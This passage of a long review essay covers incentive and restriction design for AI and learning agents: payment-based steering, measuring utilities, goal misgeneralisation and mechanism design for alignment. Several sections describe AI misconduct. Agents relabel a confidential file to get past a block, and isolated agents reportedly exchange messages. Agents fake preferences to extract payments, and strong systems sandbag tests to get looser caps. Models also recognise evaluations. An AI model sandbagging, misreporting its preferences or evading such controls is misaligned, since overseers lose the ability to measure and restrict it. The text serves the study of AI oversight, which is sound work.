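Chen also concludes that no rule is safe by default, because the safest rule for one model can be dangerous for another. Gemini 3 Pro lost only 9% of its agents under the rule that eliminated the richest, but 41% under the rule that eliminated no one until the last round. But the other six models did best under the last-round rule, and five of them lost almost no agents. A designer who didn't know which model would be used could reasonably start with that rule in this game, then test it on the actual model.

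### Changing the goal or hiding the target

Part of Chen's study compares changing agents' instructions with limiting their information in the same game. The test used GPT-5.1 and 17 combinations of resources and thresholds. The standard prompt told each agent to survive and become the richest. With that prompt, under the rule against the poorest, the game eliminated an agent with the fewest resources 87% of the time. When Chen replaced the competitive goal with a cooperative one, an attempt at internal shaping, the rate fell to 68%. When Chen kept the original goal but deleted the sentence that identified who would be eliminated, the rate fell to 65%.

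Hiding the target worked much better when the game lasted only one round. In that case, the game eliminated an agent with the least 22% of the time, compared with 81% when the prompt identified the target. Hiding the target also raised average contributions from 29% to 129% of the threshold. Over several rounds, agents saw who had been eliminated and often worked out the rule.

Chen attributes the effect to naming the target rather than to payoffs, because the payoffs stayed the same. But deleting the sentence also removed information about how agents' contributions affected their own risk. Chen's other tests suggest this information mattered. Replacing dramatic wording with neutral wording, while keeping the information, lowered the figure only from 87% to 84%.

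Secrecy also did harm under the opposite rule, which eliminated the richest agents. When agents knew the rule, the richest sometimes contributed enough to protect themselves. Hiding it raised the share of agents eliminated by 29 percentage points. Limiting what agents know can therefore remove a reason to cooperate as well as a reason to exploit.

### Instructing agents and blocking messages

Well-trained agents are still needed under good rules, because someone has to foresee what the rules should forbid, and agents differ in how they respond to them. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, tested this more directly for a restriction on communication. An organisation's agent had a confidential file and could pass it to an internal specialist or to a better-paid option outside. Sending it outside without approval broke the rules.

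Agents broke the rule in 46 of 384 runs when they had no instructions about it and nothing enforced it. When they had a detailed written rule, they never broke it or tried to. When software checked the file's original permissions and blocked forbidden transfers, agents tried to break the rule in 51 runs but never succeeded. In 44 of those 51 runs, the agent still finished the task by a permitted route, so blocking a message did not usually stop useful work.

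A weaker version of the software checked only the file's current label. Some agents changed the label through an ordinary edit and then sent the file out, causing 22 violations. An agent that does not try to break a rule is safer when enforcement has a gap like this, while enforcement protects against agents that ignore their instructions.

The written rule worked far better here than the prohibition on collusion did in the Cournot experiment. One likely reason is that agents gave up little by obeying. They could ask for approval and earn 9, instead of the 10 they would get by breaking the rule.

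A ban on communication is useful only if agents cannot get around it. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on a large scale. Even complete isolation would not stop all harmful coordination, since pricing programs can learn to collude without exchanging messages.

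## Paying learning agents whose utilities must be discovered

A designer can block a message or close a road only if it controls the system the agents use, and many designers do not. A broker, for example, cannot change the rules of someone else's auction. In *K-Implementation*, which first appeared in 2003, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) studied what such an outsider can achieve with money alone. Their designer can promise payments that depend on what the agents do, but it cannot forbid an action, fine anyone or change the game. They assume that the agents believe these promises and that the designer sees every action.

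### Promises that cost nothing

Two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them. Each hunter's payoff is:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 2 |

This game has two equilibria in which neither hunter randomises. If both hunt stag, each gets 4 and neither gains by switching. If both hunt hare, each gets 2, but a hunter who switched alone would get 0. The designer can remove the bad equilibrium by promising 2.5 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag is then better whatever the partner does (4 instead of 3 if the partner hunts stag, 2.5 instead of 2 if the partner hunts hare), so both hunt stag. Since nobody hunts stag alone, the designer never has to pay. Any promise above 2 would work.

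Promises are more expensive in the prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A player whose partner cooperates gains 2 by defecting, so the designer has to pay each cooperator more than 2. It must also promise more than 1 to a lone cooperator, but it never has to pay this because both players cooperate. The payments for mutual cooperation total slightly more than 4 every round, while cooperation raises the players' total payoff by only 4. A fine that deters defection would cost the designer nothing, but a designer who can only reward agents has to pay those that comply.

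Monderer and Tennenholtz prove a general formula for the price. If *z* is the target, *z*ᵢ is agent *i*'s part in it and *z*₋ᵢ is everyone else's, the least the designer must pay is

the sum over all agents of max [*U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ)],

where the maximum is over every action *x*ᵢ open to agent *i*. Each term is the most that one agent could gain by leaving the target alone. The designer can promise as much as it likes for all the other combinations of actions, because they won't occur. The price is therefore zero exactly when the target is already a Nash equilibrium. Moving agents from one equilibrium to another can be free, but keeping them away from every equilibrium costs money each round.

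Promises can also give agents different roles. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, two agents choose between a fast service, worth 6 to a lone user, and a slow one, worth 4. If they choose the same service, each gets half its value. The designer promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast service, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast service is now always better for the first agent and the slow one for the second, so they choose different services and the designer pays nothing. The arrangement favours the first agent, though the designer could toss a coin to decide who gets which role.

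In all these examples, the designer knows the payoffs. A free promise doesn't require knowing the exact payoffs, but the designer must know that the target is an equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that free steering is impossible in general when agents have private information.

### Steering agents that learn

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that agents avoid any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. An agent that learns by trial and error may take a long time to identify such actions. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, therefore assume only that the agents are no-regret learners. An agent's regret is the total it would have earned by always playing its best single action, minus what it did earn. Typical no-regret rules keep regret after *T* rounds below some multiple of √*T*, so the average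 regret per round falls roughly as 1/√*T*.

The stag-hunt promise is strong enough for these learners, but other free promises may not be. A promise can make the target action only as good as an alternative in some cases, and a learner can then choose the alternative without regret. Zhang and colleagues add a small bonus, *α*, to break such ties. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an agent that plays its part in the target equilibrium receives

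- *α* if everyone else does too,
- 1 + *α* if anyone else does not.

The larger payment covers the most an agent could lose because another agent departed from the target. Playing the target action is therefore better than any alternative by at least *α* in every round.

This limits how often agents can deviate from the target. Suppose two agents each have a regret of at most √*T* over *T* rounds. Each deviation adds at least the bonus *α* to an agent's regret, so the agent can deviate in at most √*T*/*α* rounds. Over 10,000 rounds with a bonus of 0.1, that is at most 10% of the time. The designer pays each agent at most 0.2 per round on average, up to 0.1 for the bonus and up to 0.1 for its partner's deviations. Over 100 million rounds, the designer can lower the bonus to 0.01. Each agent then deviates at most 1% of the time and receives at most 0.02 per round on average.

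The average payment shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the total keeps growing. In the example, the limit on the total paid to each agent rises from 2,000 to 2 million. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget can work for every no-regret learner. In their proof, two agents can settle on a good equilibrium or a bad one. After some time, they play the bad one unless the designer offers enough to upset it. When the designer does, they choose actions that collect more than half a unit between them, so a budget of 100 can pay for fewer than 200 such rounds. The regret from those rounds is limited, so the agents still count as no-regret learners even though they spend nearly all their time at the bad equilibrium.

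Less stubborn learners may need less money. In Baumann and colleagues' stag hunt, for example, cooperation survived after the planner stopped paying.

### Games with several moves

The result changes when agents move in turn, as in poker. An agent's strategy then includes what it would do in situations that never arise. A designer who can inspect the agents' programs might see these plans, but a designer who only watches the game sees the moves they make. Zhang and colleagues find that this difference matters:

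| Game and what the designer sees | Largest payment needed in a round | Average payment shrinks like |
|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous choice, actions seen | fixed | *T*^(−1/4) |
| Several moves, full strategies seen | fixed | *T*^(−1/4) |
| Several moves, only actual moves seen | grows like *T*^(1/8) | *T*^(−1/8) |

When the designer sees only the moves, no fixed limit on payments per round works for every game. The proof uses a stag hunt with many players. When everyone hunts hare, the designer must reward someone for hunting stag, but without having to pay everyone once they all hunt stag. It can do this only at a point in the game that play rarely reaches, so the reward must be large to affect the player's average payoff, and it must grow with the number of players.

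This worst case may be uncommon. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on benchmark games using a standard learning algorithm for poker. In most games, a maximum payment of 8 or less was enough to bring the learners to the exact target.

Some target equilibria require advice as well as payments, because payments alone may not hold agents to the right probabilities when they randomise. Zhang and colleagues let the designer privately recommend an action to each agent and pay those that follow it, much like the mediator who tosses a coin to choose a message format. This also lets the designer steer agents to equilibria in which their actions are coordinated.

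### Measuring utilities with payments

The designer in the 2023 paper knows the game, including every agent's utility. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption. Its designer initially knows only who the agents are, which actions they have, and that their utilities lie between 0 and 1.

Raising the payment for one action until the agent switches to it measures the agent's preference, provided the agent responds at once. A no-regret learner also responds to past payments. If it has done much better than any fixed action would have, it can make poor choices for many rounds without accumulating regret, and its behaviour in those rounds reveals nothing about its utilities.

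Zhang and colleagues instead have the designer play against the agent. The agent tries to maximise its utility plus the payment, and the designer tries to minimise that sum. Suppose action A is worth 0.7 to the agent and action B is worth 0.4. The designer starts by offering 1 for each. Whenever the agent chooses one action, the designer moves a little of the payment from that action to the other, so the offers always add up to 2.

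The agent is indifferent between the actions when the offers are 0.85 for A and 1.15 for B, because either action then gives it 1.55. The offer for B is 0.3 higher, which offsets the agent's 0.3 higher utility for A. The offers may keep moving above and below these values, but their averages converge to them. The designer can adjust the offers without knowing the utilities, because each adjustment depends only on what the agent chose.

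With several agents, each one's preferences may depend on what the others do, so the designer measures one agent at a time. It signals to each of the others which action to take and pays 2 for obeying, which is more than any agent could gain by disobeying. It repeats the measurement for every combination of the others' actions. The designer also signals to an agent when it is measuring that agent's utility. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has low regret under each signal separately, which prevents its earlier gains from distorting the measurement.

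### How long it takes and what it costs

Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. The number of rounds also grows as a power of the number of possible action combinations, which makes the method impractical for large games. Ten agents with ten actions each have 10 billion combinations. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns a whole game needs a number of rounds at least roughly proportional to the number of combinations.

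A careless agent's utilities are also harder to measure. If an agent's regret over *T* rounds can be as large as √*T*, measuring its utilities to within 0.01 takes at least 2,500 rounds. With fewer rounds, the designer cannot distinguish an agent that makes mistakes from a more careful one with slightly different preferences.

Measuring the agent's utilities is also expensive. In the two-action example, the designer pays about as much per round as the full range of the agent's utility. Zhang and colleagues show that the minimum total payment grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds needed.

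After measuring the agents' utilities, the designer works out the best outcome it can afford and steers the agents there, adding a little to each payment to allow for errors. Sustaining that outcome may require permanent payments. If mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma were worth 10 per round to the designer, it would make sense to pay slightly more than 4 for it. Over time, the designer's average result approaches the best it could have guaranteed if it had known the utilities from the start. The shortfall shrinks like *T*^(−1/4), because the measuring phase takes up a smaller share of the total time.

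Even a perfect measurement shows only how an agent ranks its own actions, not how much other agents' actions help or harm it, which also matters for social welfare. Suppose we add 3 to each player's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma whenever its partner defects. Defecting still beats cooperating by 2 or 1, depending on what the partner does, so the players respond to every payment exactly as before. But mutual defection now gives each player 4, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The designer could not tell from the players' behaviour which game they were playing, or whether cooperation was worth paying for. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the designer its own utility for each outcome. A regulator who cares about the agents' welfare would have to measure these effects in another way.

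### Adjusting the incentive during play

*Adaptive Incentive Design* (2018) takes a related approach from control theory. A planner repeatedly observes the agents' latest choices, updates its estimate of their preferences, and sets incentives that would make the target an equilibrium if the estimate were right. This usually needs much less data than learning every payoff separately, because the planner assumes a formula for the agents' preferences and estimates only a few numbers in it. If the formula is wrong, more data may not correct the error.

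In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) charge each agent for the harm its current behaviour does to others, without estimating preferences. Each new charge is a weighted average of the previous charge and the current harm, as in the Δ-tolling scheme for roads. If the charges and the agents' behaviour both stop changing, each agent is paying the Pigouvian tax, so the outcome is the best for the group.

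Suppose drivers choose between a narrow road, whose delay equals the share *x* of drivers using it, and a wide road, whose delay is always 1. With a toll *p* on the narrow road, drivers divide so that *x* + *p* = 1. The harm one more driver does on the narrow road is also *x*. With no toll, everyone takes the narrow road and the harm is 1. If the authority moves the toll a fifth of the way towards the current harm each time, it charges 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.39, and the toll approaches 0.5. Half the drivers then use each road, which minimises total delay. If the authority instead sets the toll equal to the latest harm, the toll alternates forever between 1, which empties the narrow road, and 0, which fills it again.

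Maheshwari and colleagues therefore make the charges change more slowly than the agents' behaviour. They prove for several kinds of learning rule that tolls starting close enough to the best ones converge to them, even while drivers are still learning. Oesterle's simulations of Δ-tolling had left this open. The proof assumes that each set of tolls has only one equilibrium. The designer also has to know how each agent's costs vary with its behaviour. For roads, the designer can get this information from traffic counts and delay formulas, but an agent's private costs may be much harder to observe.

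The best method depends on what the designer already knows. *Dynamic interventions with limited knowledge in network games* (Shakarami, Cherukuri and Monshizadeh, 2022) gives separate methods for a designer who knows the whole game, only which agents affect which others, only an estimate of the best outcome, or none of these. A designer who knows the whole game can set a single incentive and leave it in place. All four methods assume that agents have quadratic payoffs and steadily adjust their actions in the direction that raises their own payoff.

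### Recent results and their limits

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) extends steering to very large populations using mean-field games, which describe a crowd by its overall behaviour instead of tracking every pair of agents. The designer knows neither the agents' rewards nor how their actions change the situations they face. To learn both, it has to pay agents to try unfamiliar actions while also moving them towards the target. The paper proves that the total gap between actual and desired behaviour grows more slowly than the number of rounds, as do the total payments beyond those of a scheme that keeps the target stable. The proof does not cover cases where crowding changes how agents move from one situation to another.

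*Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) proves a similar result for a planner who estimates agents' preferences while setting incentives. The planner's average error, compared with that of a planner who knew the preferences, shrinks to zero.

But a planner learns nothing from some incentives. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) points out that a planner can learn agents' costs only while their responses vary smoothly with the incentive. A factory that has already stopped emitting, for example, will not respond to a slightly higher tax. The planner cannot know in advance which incentives are informative, because that depends on the costs it is trying to learn. It may have to try incentives that are worse in the short run to get useful information.

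### When agents do not fit the assumptions

All these methods require the agent to value the payment. Suppose the agent with utilities of 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B ignores money and always chooses A. The designer keeps shifting the payment towards B until it offers 0 for A and 2 for B. This implies a utility gap of 2, but the largest possible gap is 1, so the designer can tell that something is wrong. If the agent instead values money half as much as the designer assumed, the designer measures a gap of 0.6 rather than the true 0.3. That is still the right amount to pay for a switch, but comparing it with another agent's utility would be misleading, because the two agents may value money differently.

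The agent must also keep learning, because one whose training has ended may not respond to a new payment. The no-regret assumption is otherwise fairly undemanding. It covers many learning rules, and Zhang and colleagues' 2025 method works even if the agents coordinate their choices or start out ignorant of their own utilities. The method therefore helps with a difficulty raised in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), that agents may not fully know their own objectives. But if an agent's preferences change after the designer measures them, the payments will be based on outdated preferences.

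A more serious problem is an agent that understands why the designer is paying it. Suppose the designer wants the agent to choose B. The agent prefers A by 0.3 but acts as if it preferred A by 0.8. If the measurement lasts 1,000 rounds, the agent loses at most about 500 by refusing worthwhile offers of B. Afterwards, the designer pays about 0.8 per round for B when 0.3 would have been enough, so the agent recovers its loss within another 1,000 rounds and profits from then on.

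The no-regret assumption rules this out, because the deception gives the agent a large regret during the measurement. But regret only compares what the agent earned with what other choices would have earned under the same payments, and ignores how its choices affect later offers. An agent can therefore have a large regret and still earn more than it would by acting on its true preferences. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023) finds that an agent that knows how the designer estimates its preferences can get higher payments by acting on false ones. The agent could similarly hide an ability so that the designer pays it to develop that ability.

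Offering every agent the same price reduces this temptation when there are many agents, because each agent's behaviour has little effect on that price. The 2025 method lacks this protection because it measures and pays each agent individually.

### What a restriction would need instead

In the stag hunt, the designer could ban hunting hare, and in the prisoner's dilemma it could ban defection. Either ban would work whether or not the agents value money, keep learning or reveal their preferences honestly. Banning defection would also avoid the payment of more than 4 per round. The designer needs to know which outcome it wants and have the power to make the other actions impossible. Monderer and Tennenholtz's designer lacks that power.

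Banning both agents from the same service would not help in the game with two services. If the designer closed the slow service, both agents would share the fast one and get 3 each, instead of the 6 and 4 they get when they separate. To separate them by restriction, the designer would have to ban each agent from a different service, which treats them as unequally as the promises did.

Restrictions also reveal less about preferences. If the designer bans an agent's favourite action, the designer can see which one the agent chooses next. Repeating this reveals how the agent ranks its actions, but not how much it prefers one to another. The designer therefore cannot tell whether a ban lowers the agent's utility a little or a lot.

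Agents again have a reason to mislead a designer who watches them before choosing a restriction. Oesterle's governor in the two-firm market estimated prices and costs from the firms' behaviour before limiting their output. A firm that expected this could have changed its output while it was being observed to get a more favourable limit.

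## When training leaves the objective unknown

The methods for learning utilities through payments assume that an agent has stable preferences and reveals them through its choices. Training makes both assumptions doubtful. A developer chooses the reward, but the trained agent's objective is a by-product of training. It may be an *opaque objective*, which the designer can neither read from the agent nor infer with certainty from its behaviour.

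### Reward and learned objective

Training can reinforce habits that earned reward only because of how the developer arranged the training environment. This can happen even when the reward function is exactly right, because training does not copy that function into the agent.

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still cleared the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

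In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation, but it pursues something other than what the designer rewarded. For example, rewards could not teach game-playing agents to prefer a coin to the end of the level, because the coin was always there during training. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But a designer has to notice such a coincidence before correcting it, and nobody can list every one in the training of a large language model.

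A restriction would have prevented the wrong outcome without producing the right one. If the designer added a gate that opened only for an agent holding the coin, an agent that had learned to ignore coins would get stuck there.

### Behaviour that fits several objectives

Moving the coin shows which of the two objectives an agent has. Other objectives are harder to tell apart. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data of a given kind.

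Suppose an agent can wait, which is worth 1 to it, or press a button that turns on a red or a green light with equal probability. One agent values either light at 2. Another values green at 4 and red at 0. Pressing is worth 2 on average to both, so both press, and a designer who watches them will see no difference in their choices. Paying them to wait doesn't distinguish them either, because both switch to waiting when the designer offers more than 1. But if a fault makes the light always red, the first agent keeps pressing and the second stops.

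Some ambiguity is harmless. An agent that gains 5 on entering a room and loses 5 on leaving it behaves like one that is indifferent to the room, as long as every journey starts and ends outside. How much ambiguity a designer can accept therefore depends on what the designer wants to predict. Predicting behaviour after the environment changes may require information that the designer cannot get from the old environment.

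The designer also has to assume something about the agent's competence. An agent that runs past a coin may not want it, or may not recognise it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's objective from its mistakes, even if we favour the simplest explanation.

### Preferences measured from choices

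For language models, researchers can at least ask. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. If outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) with variance *σ*²(*x*), the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

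Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

Such utilities fit badly if a model answers at random or in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer circular preferences and fitted the utilities better. No developer would have chosen some of the results. For instance, GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others. The researchers also retrained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which is internal shaping with a direct measure of the target.

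The main criticism is that the answers depend on how the researcher asks. A model with no preference still has to pick one of the two options, so a slight habit can look like a value. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders to offset any preference for the first option, but this does not correct for other effects of wording. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that leading models' preferences were unstable across question formats, and that small changes in method could change a study's conclusions.

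Later evidence is more mixed. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with what they did in a virtual environment where choices had costs and rewards. The two often agreed, more so in some models than in others, but answers to a questionnaire changed when the researchers altered the prompts. These methods seem to measure a real property of a model under a particular prompt, so a designer could rely on the measurements only where the agent's instructions resemble those in the test.

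A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 5 can tell evaluations from real use when asked, although it rarely mentions this in more realistic tests.

### Hidden preferences and hidden abilities

Bergemann and colleagues, who call their paper preliminary, assume that the designer knows neither what an AI agent prefers nor what it can do. They say "preferences" may be shorthand for consistent behaviour under given instructions, so the theory does not require the agent to want anything in a human sense.

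An agent's *type* consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, its beliefs and the quality of the information it will receive. The agent knows its type, while the designer can only assign a probability to each type. The agent first makes a report, which can be a statement, a test score or a record of past behaviour. The designer responds with a recommended plan and a schedule of rewards that it committed to in advance. The agent then learns more about its situation and acts.

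Both approaches fit into the reward schedule, because a reward of minus infinity stands for a prohibition.

An agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't fake an ability it lacks, because it would have no way to pass. Tests of preferences don't offer the same protection against faking, because a badly aligned system may be able to do everything in the test that a well-aligned one does.

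Bergemann and colleagues then prove a version of the *revelation principle*, a standard result in mechanism design. If an elaborate system of tests, interviews and rules produces a certain outcome in equilibrium, the designer can produce the same outcome with a simpler system, in which the agent reports its type honestly and then follows the recommendation. The designer promises to give each type the treatment it would have obtained under the elaborate system. The agent then has no reason to lie about its type, because if imitating another type would benefit it, it would already have done so under the elaborate system.

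The principle means that the designer only has to consider systems that make honesty and obedience in the agents' interest. If none of these gives the desired outcome, a cleverer test won't either. The principle doesn't imply that agents are honest. The rewards must also deter agents from combining dishonesty with disobedience, as when an agent poses as weak to get loose permissions and then uses the ability it concealed. Even then, the designer knows only that good behaviour is an equilibrium, and there may be worse ones, which Oesterle and Sharon's way of scoring restrictions would count.

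### Sandbagging

*Sandbagging* means deliberately doing badly on a test. AI companies decide how widely to release a model partly by testing what it can do, so a model that anticipated this could gain by underperforming.

In Bergemann and colleagues' example, the situation is a number *θ*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The designer wants the action to equal *θ*, but the system prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The loss is the squared distance between the action and *θ*. The designer can cap the action, for instance with a spending limit. A lower cap reduces overshooting, but it also prevents the right action when *θ* is high. Raising a cap *a* slightly changes the designer's expected payoff at the rate

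(1 − *a*)² − *b*²,

so the best cap for a system of known bias is 1 − *b*, or the highest action the system can take if that is lower.

Now suppose the system is equally likely to be a weak one, which can take actions up to 0.7, or a strong one, which can take actions up to 1.

| | Weak system | Strong system | Best caps when the system can sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong system more biased | bias 0.1, ideal cap 0.7 | bias 0.4, ideal cap 0.6 | 0.7 for both |
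| Strong system less biased | bias 0.4, ideal cap 0.6 | bias 0.1, ideal cap 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.9 |

If the strong system is more biased than the weak one, the designer would like to give it the tighter cap. But the strong system would then fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap, so the designer can do no better than to give both the same cap. If the strong system is less biased, it gets the looser cap by showing abilities that the weak system can't imitate. The designer then does as well as if it had known which system it was dealing with.

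In the first case, the common cap still provides most of the benefit of an ideal cap. The strong system's average loss is 0.078, compared with 0.075 under its ideal cap and 0.117 with no cap. However, the designer loses any benefit from testing. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this holds whenever bias rises with ability.

The example assumes that each level of ability has a single, known bias, so a designer who cannot read a system's objective must still know how bias varies with ability. That may be no easier to measure. Better tests could also weaken the incentive to sandbag. For example, some researchers have tried adding noise inside a model to bring out abilities it is hiding.

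### Lower bias or less uncertainty

A developer may have to choose between a training method that reduces bias on average and one that makes the bias easier to predict. Bergemann and colleagues call a narrow spread in the designer's beliefs about bias *interpretability*. If every system can take any action, and *m* and *v* are the mean and variance of the bias, a system with no restrictions causes an average loss of *m*² + *v*. The best cap is

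1 − √(*m*² + *v*),

provided the bias is never larger than this cap. Lower average bias and lower uncertainty are therefore interchangeable when the designer sets the cap.

Average bias and variance are not interchangeable in their effect on the loss. Suppose one training method always produces a bias of 0.3, while another produces 0.06 or 0.42 with equal probability. In both cases *m*² + *v* is 0.09, so the best cap is 0.7. Under that cap, the expected loss is 0.054 for the predictable method and 0.047 for the unpredictable one, because the cap restricts the system often when its bias is large and less often when its bias is small. A designer who can restrict a system may therefore do better to accept more uncertainty about its bias in exchange for a lower average.

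When the average bias is high, more uncertainty around that average can even help. But better alignment makes interpretability more valuable, because a designer gives a well-aligned system more freedom and so has more to lose from a surprise.

The comparison is between training methods, before anyone examines the finished system. Examining the system can still help. If the designer in the example could measure the actual system's bias and set its cap accordingly, the loss would fall from 0.047 to about 0.040.

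### Permissions and rewards in the same setting

Bergemann and colleagues also directly compare restricting an AI system's actions with rewarding them. In their model, a strong AI system acts and a weaker one monitors it. The monitor can detect the strong system's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, but does not know *θ*. The monitor may also be biased. The human can give the monitor one of three powers: to approve the strong system or replace it with a fixed action of 0.5, to choose which actions to permit, or to set rewards for each action.

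If the strong system has a bias of 0.3 and the monitor has none, letting the monitor choose the permitted actions leaves a loss of 0.054. Rewards remove the loss, because the monitor can penalize higher actions just enough to cancel the bias. If the system ignored the rewards, the loss would be 0.09, so rewards are the better choice unless the chance of that is above 60%. For Weitzman's factory, a chance of just over 1% was enough to favour the limit, because the tax had so little advantage over it.

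The ranking can change if the monitor is biased. The next table gives the human's average loss when the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the strong system has either a bias of 0.3 or none.

| Chance that the strong system is biased | Approve or replace | Choose permitted actions | Set rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 |

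A monitor that uses rewards always steers the strong system to the action the monitor prefers, so the human loses 0.01 in every case. A monitor that can only approve or replace leaves an unbiased system alone and does no harm. The more confident the human is in the strong system, the less power the monitor should have.

The human can also limit the monitor to a menu of reward schedules. Each schedule cancels one level of bias, but rewards the strong system for an extreme action if the monitor has chosen the wrong schedule. In theory, even a biased monitor then picks the right schedule, and the loss is zero. I would be wary of this in practice, because an honest mistake can also lead to the extreme action. If the monitor underestimates the bias by 0.1, the strong system takes the extreme action in a tenth of all situations.

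With two strong systems, the designer can make each one's reward depend on the difference between their actions. If the designer knows that the systems' biases pull in opposite directions and exactly how they are related, the designer can infer both biases from this difference, and the rewards can almost cancel them. The designer doesn't need to know either bias on its own, but the method no longer works perfectly if the biases are unrelated.

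### Contracts when the agent's actions are unknown

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, the economist Gabriel Carroll (2015) considered a designer who knows only some of the agent's possible actions. Suppose the designer knows one method, which produces output worth 100 and costs the agent 25. The agent may also have methods the designer has never thought of.

If the designer offers half of the output, the known method gives the agent 50 − 25 = 25. The agent will switch only to a method that gives it at least as much. Since its costs cannot be negative, half of the output must then average at least 25, which leaves at least 25 for the designer. This holds whatever else the agent can do. If the known method produces *y* at a cost of *k*, and the agent's share is *s*, the designer gets at least

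(1 − *s*)(*y* − *k*/*s*).

This is highest when *s* = √(*k*/*y*), which is a half in the example. Carroll proved that no other contract gives a better guarantee. A bonus of 50 for output of at least 60, for instance, pays the same for the known method. But if the agent knows a free way to produce exactly 60, it will use that, and the designer keeps only 10.

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, points out a serious limitation of Carroll's result, which assumes that no action could severely harm the designer. According to the agenda, we should not rule out such actions, corporate sabotage for example, when the agent is an AI. Suppose the agent discovers a free gamble that produces 200 half the time and loses 1,000 otherwise. The designer cannot make the agent pay for losses, so the agent expects 50 from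 the gamble and takes it. The designer loses 450 on average.

Changing the agent's share would not make the contract safe, because the agent bears none of the loss. The designer would have to prevent losses of that size by restricting the agent, for example by limiting how much money it can commit. According to UK AISI, how best to balance reducing the chance of harm with keeping the agent useful is an open problem. The contract also protects only against unknown actions, not an unknown objective, because it works only if the agent wants its share.

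### What each approach must know

Payments work only if the agents value them. The model in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026), which combines permissions with incentives over many periods, suggests it is only partly right that restrictions instead require a list of what the agents can do.

Tian separates the actions an agent is able to take from those the designer permits, and the agent chooses from the actions in both sets. Suppose an agent can read, edit and delete files, and the designer permits reading, editing and publishing. The agent can then only read or edit. The designer doesn't need to know that the agent can delete files or that it can't publish them.

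A designer who blocks everything except a list of permitted actions therefore doesn't need to know everything the agent can do, whereas a list of forbidden actions leaves available any ability the designer omits. Permitted actions can still combine to produce an outcome the designer wanted to prevent, as when the agents in Abdullah X's experiment relabelled a confidential file with an ordinary edit and then sent it out. The agent must also be unable to get around the block. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026).

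Choosing the *best* set of permissions takes more knowledge, because the designer has to predict what the agent will do with the freedom it has left. In Tian's model, the designer starts with a probability distribution over the agent's objectives and abilities and knows how they are likely to change. The designer still needs information about utilities, but uses a forecast instead of exact knowledge, much as Weitzman's regulator works with a distribution of costs.

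Inside the permitted set, the agent still needs a reason to do what the designer recommends. In one version of the model, an agent that prefers action *a*₀ loses *γ*(*a* − *a*₀)²/2 by taking action *a* instead. It follows a recommendation *a* if

*γ*(*a* − *a*₀) = the marginal effect on today's reward + *δ* × the marginal effect on the value of its future,

where *δ* is the weight it gives to the next period. If *γ* is 2, *a*₀ is 0.5 and the designer wants 0.8, the two effects must add up to 0.6. If rewards can supply only 0.4, the prospect of wider permissions later has to supply the other 0.2.

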